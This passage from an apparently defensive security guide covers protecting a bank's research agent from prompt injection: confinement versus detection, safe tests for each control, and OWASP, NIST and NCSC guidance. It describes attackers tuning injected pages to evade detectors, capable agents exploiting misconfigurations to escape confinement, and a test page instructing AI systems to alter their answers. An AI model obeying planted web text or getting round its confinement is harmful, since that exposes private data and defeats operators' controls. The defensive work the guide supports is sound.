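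Attackers make this worse by choosing their attacks deliberately. As with the skill scanners, they can search in private for a page that passes both checks and then use it every time. The average miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker will succeed.

Jarmak therefore recommends a second check that covers failures the first can't detect, and warns that asking another model for the same judgement adds little. Two injection detectors may well both miss an attack written in polite, businesslike language. It is better to pair a detector with a rule that switches off web access, because an attack's wording doesn't affect the rule. The rule could still fail because of a programming mistake, but finding wording that fools the detector doesn't help an attacker find that mistake.

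### The argument for confinement first

Confinement limits what the agent can reach or do, while detection tries to recognise an attack. Many security specialists recommend starting with confinement, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No known method prevents every injection.
2. Confinement works the same way whether or not an injection has fooled the model.
3. A team that can't install everything at once should start with the controls that still protect it when others fail.
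4. The team should therefore confine the agent first and add detection afterwards.

Premise 1 has good support. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them. He advises developers to judge the potential harm by assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the model's tools. For the bank, that means considering what a stranger could do with the agent's email tool and the open merger folder.

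Premise 2 is true of the model's judgement, but a skilled model can still get out of its confinement. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A newer model may be harder to fool but also better at getting around a badly written rule, so the rules need testing each time the model changes.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 agents that seems to support confining them. Sandboxing cut an agent's residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation at the level of a container or cloud service cut it by a factor of about six. These figures come from risk scores, not counts of successful attacks, and the assessors gave credit for defences such as isolation, so isolated agents were bound to score better to some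 extent.

The strongest objection to confinement is that it removes what people want from an agent. An email assistant, for example, is of little use if it may not read a stranger's email and then reply to it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful. It says fixed rules alone may not strike the right balance and suggests adding classifiers. Like the objection to fixed plans, this one is weak for the analyst's question but strong for research in which each search depends on a private fact.

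Another objection is that models are becoming so hard to fool that confinement will soon cost more than it saves. That depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leaked deal would cost the bank £10 million and that keeping public and private work apart costs £20,000 a year in lost time. Separation then pays for itself if it prevents a leak that had more than a 0.2% chance of happening that year. Claude Opus 5's result on the Gray Swan benchmark implies that each attack has about a 0.13% chance of success, so two skilled attempts a year would pass that threshold if each success caused a leak. For an agent that reads only restaurant reviews, the same calculation would favour leaving it unconfined.

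Better resistance to injection also doesn't prevent careless queries or keep an agent from overstepping when there is no attacker. The bank's team should therefore focus its effort on confinement first, though this argument doesn't hold for every agent. If the model's provider includes an injection detector at no extra charge, the bank should still turn it on right away.

### How to test each control safely

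A team can test all of this with fake secrets and harmless files, on a copy of the pipeline that isn't connected to real documents.

| Control | Safe test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Address check | Put a harmless page on an internal test address, then request it directly, through a redirect and through a domain name that points to it | Three refusals, and no visits in the test server's log |
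| Browser sandbox | Inspect the processes of a browser that the real service has started | Renderers show their restrictions, and the launch command doesn't turn off the sandbox |
| File scan | Serve the EICAR file, first alone and then inside a ZIP file | The scanner flags both |
| Injection detector | Serve a page that tells AI systems to add a harmless word to their answer | The detector flags it, and the word doesn't appear |
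| Web switch-off | Open a test folder, then tell the agent to search | The program refuses |
| Data-loss prevention | Plant a fake offer price and have the agent send it in exact, paraphrased and encoded form | The exact form never leaves |
| Approval gate | Replace the email tool with one that only records messages, then refuse a request, let one expire and change the recipient of an approved one | The mock tool records no message in any of the three cases |
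| Log | Compare it with the list of tests, then try to delete an entry with the agent's credentials | Every test appears, and the deletion fails |

The EICAR file is a harmless 68-character string that antivirus companies have agreed to report as malware. Detecting it shows that the scanner is running and connected to the pipeline, but not how well the scanner would detect real malware. In the data-loss test, the paraphrased and encoded versions will probably get through, which will show the bank how much it relies on other controls.

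Each test also needs a counterpart that checks for the opposite result, because an address check that refuses every address would pass the first test in the table, and so would a crashed fetch tool. Jarmak recommends checking that a forbidden action fails, that the permitted one succeeds, and that similar dangerous actions stay blocked. The team should also switch off each control in turn and confirm that the pipeline blocks or continues as planned.

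A run can produce a good final report and still be unsafe. Jarmak cites AgentS4D, a benchmark of risky workspace tasks, in which 66.22% of 6,560 runs both completed the task and triggered a warning sign of unsafe behaviour. The tester has to read the log of queries and tool calls as well as the answer.

The fake offer price is worth keeping in the real folder after the tests. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it, so if it appears in outgoing traffic, something has gone wrong. The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices suggest planting such "canaries" to detect agents that get access they shouldn't have. The practices also call for operators to confirm that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident.

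### What OWASP, NIST and the NCSC ask for

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, worked with more than 100 specialists on a top ten of agent risks for 2026. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, presents a late draft of the list and its main mitigations. The first risk is goal hijack, in which planted text redirects the agent. Others include unexpected code execution, compromised add-ons, and attackers exploiting people's trust in an agent to get harmful actions approved. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs.

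NIST's guidance is spread over several documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from 9 November, defines terms for attacks and mitigations so that later guides can use them consistently. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is closer to a checklist, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. Its definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it counts those as instructed by an adversary. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles from October that apply to ordinary businesses and state that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

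Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published less detail but a clearer order of priorities. David C wants safeguards that don't depend on a language model to come before attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that in August the centre urged organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

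| | OWASP | NIST | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | Narrow tools, sandboxing, credentials tied to one workflow | Least access, a strict network allowlist where possible, a monitored gateway | Fixed safeguards outside the model, and no more privilege than the author of the text has |
| Hostile text | "Intent firewalls" and prompt sanitising | Access decisions by fixed rule, separate from what the agent decides to try | Marking outside text can help, but lists of bad phrases are easy to evade |
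| People | Approval for each action | A person involved when the stakes rise | Oversight |
| Records | Log everything, with its source | A tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter | Tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output |

The sources disagree most clearly about when to require human approval. Asking an analyst to approve every action would produce too many prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight". NIST's approach, which reserves human approval for high-stakes actions, fits the evidence on human attention better.

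David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs can reveal an attack before it succeeds. But logs don't help much if nobody can act on them in time. In the AI Risk Quadrant assessment, 37% of agents scored well on logging and poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm, and 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react.

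The NCSC also co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with ASD's ACSC and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance suggests considering simpler solutions than an agent for repetitive tasks. It also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The bank could start by using the agent for several months on questions that involve no private documents.

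### What a small team should add first

A small team building a similar agent could work in this order:

1. Remove what the agent doesn't need, and separate public from private work. This takes little code and stops the most damaging leak. The email tool should write only to the person who asked for the report.
2. Replace the browser with a plain fetch tool if the agent can still read the sites it needs. If it can't, turn the browser sandbox on and automate updates. An unsandboxed browser can hand over its machine without any mistake by the model.
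3. Add the address check and the firewall. Internal services often have no password, and both rules are cheap to run.
4. Start the log, under separate credentials, before the agent handles anything private.
5. Put gates on opening the folder and on any message to an outsider. Two or three prompts per run leave the analyst time to read each one.
6. Give users disarmed copies of downloaded files, and add hash lookups. An agent that delivers only text can do without most of this.
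7. Block the few names that must never leave. A short list takes minutes to set up, while a full data-loss prevention product can wait until the team has more staff or more secrets.

The order of the steps depends on what the agent does. A team whose agent runs downloaded code should make isolating that code the first step, and one whose agent passes many office files to users should move the sixth step up to second.
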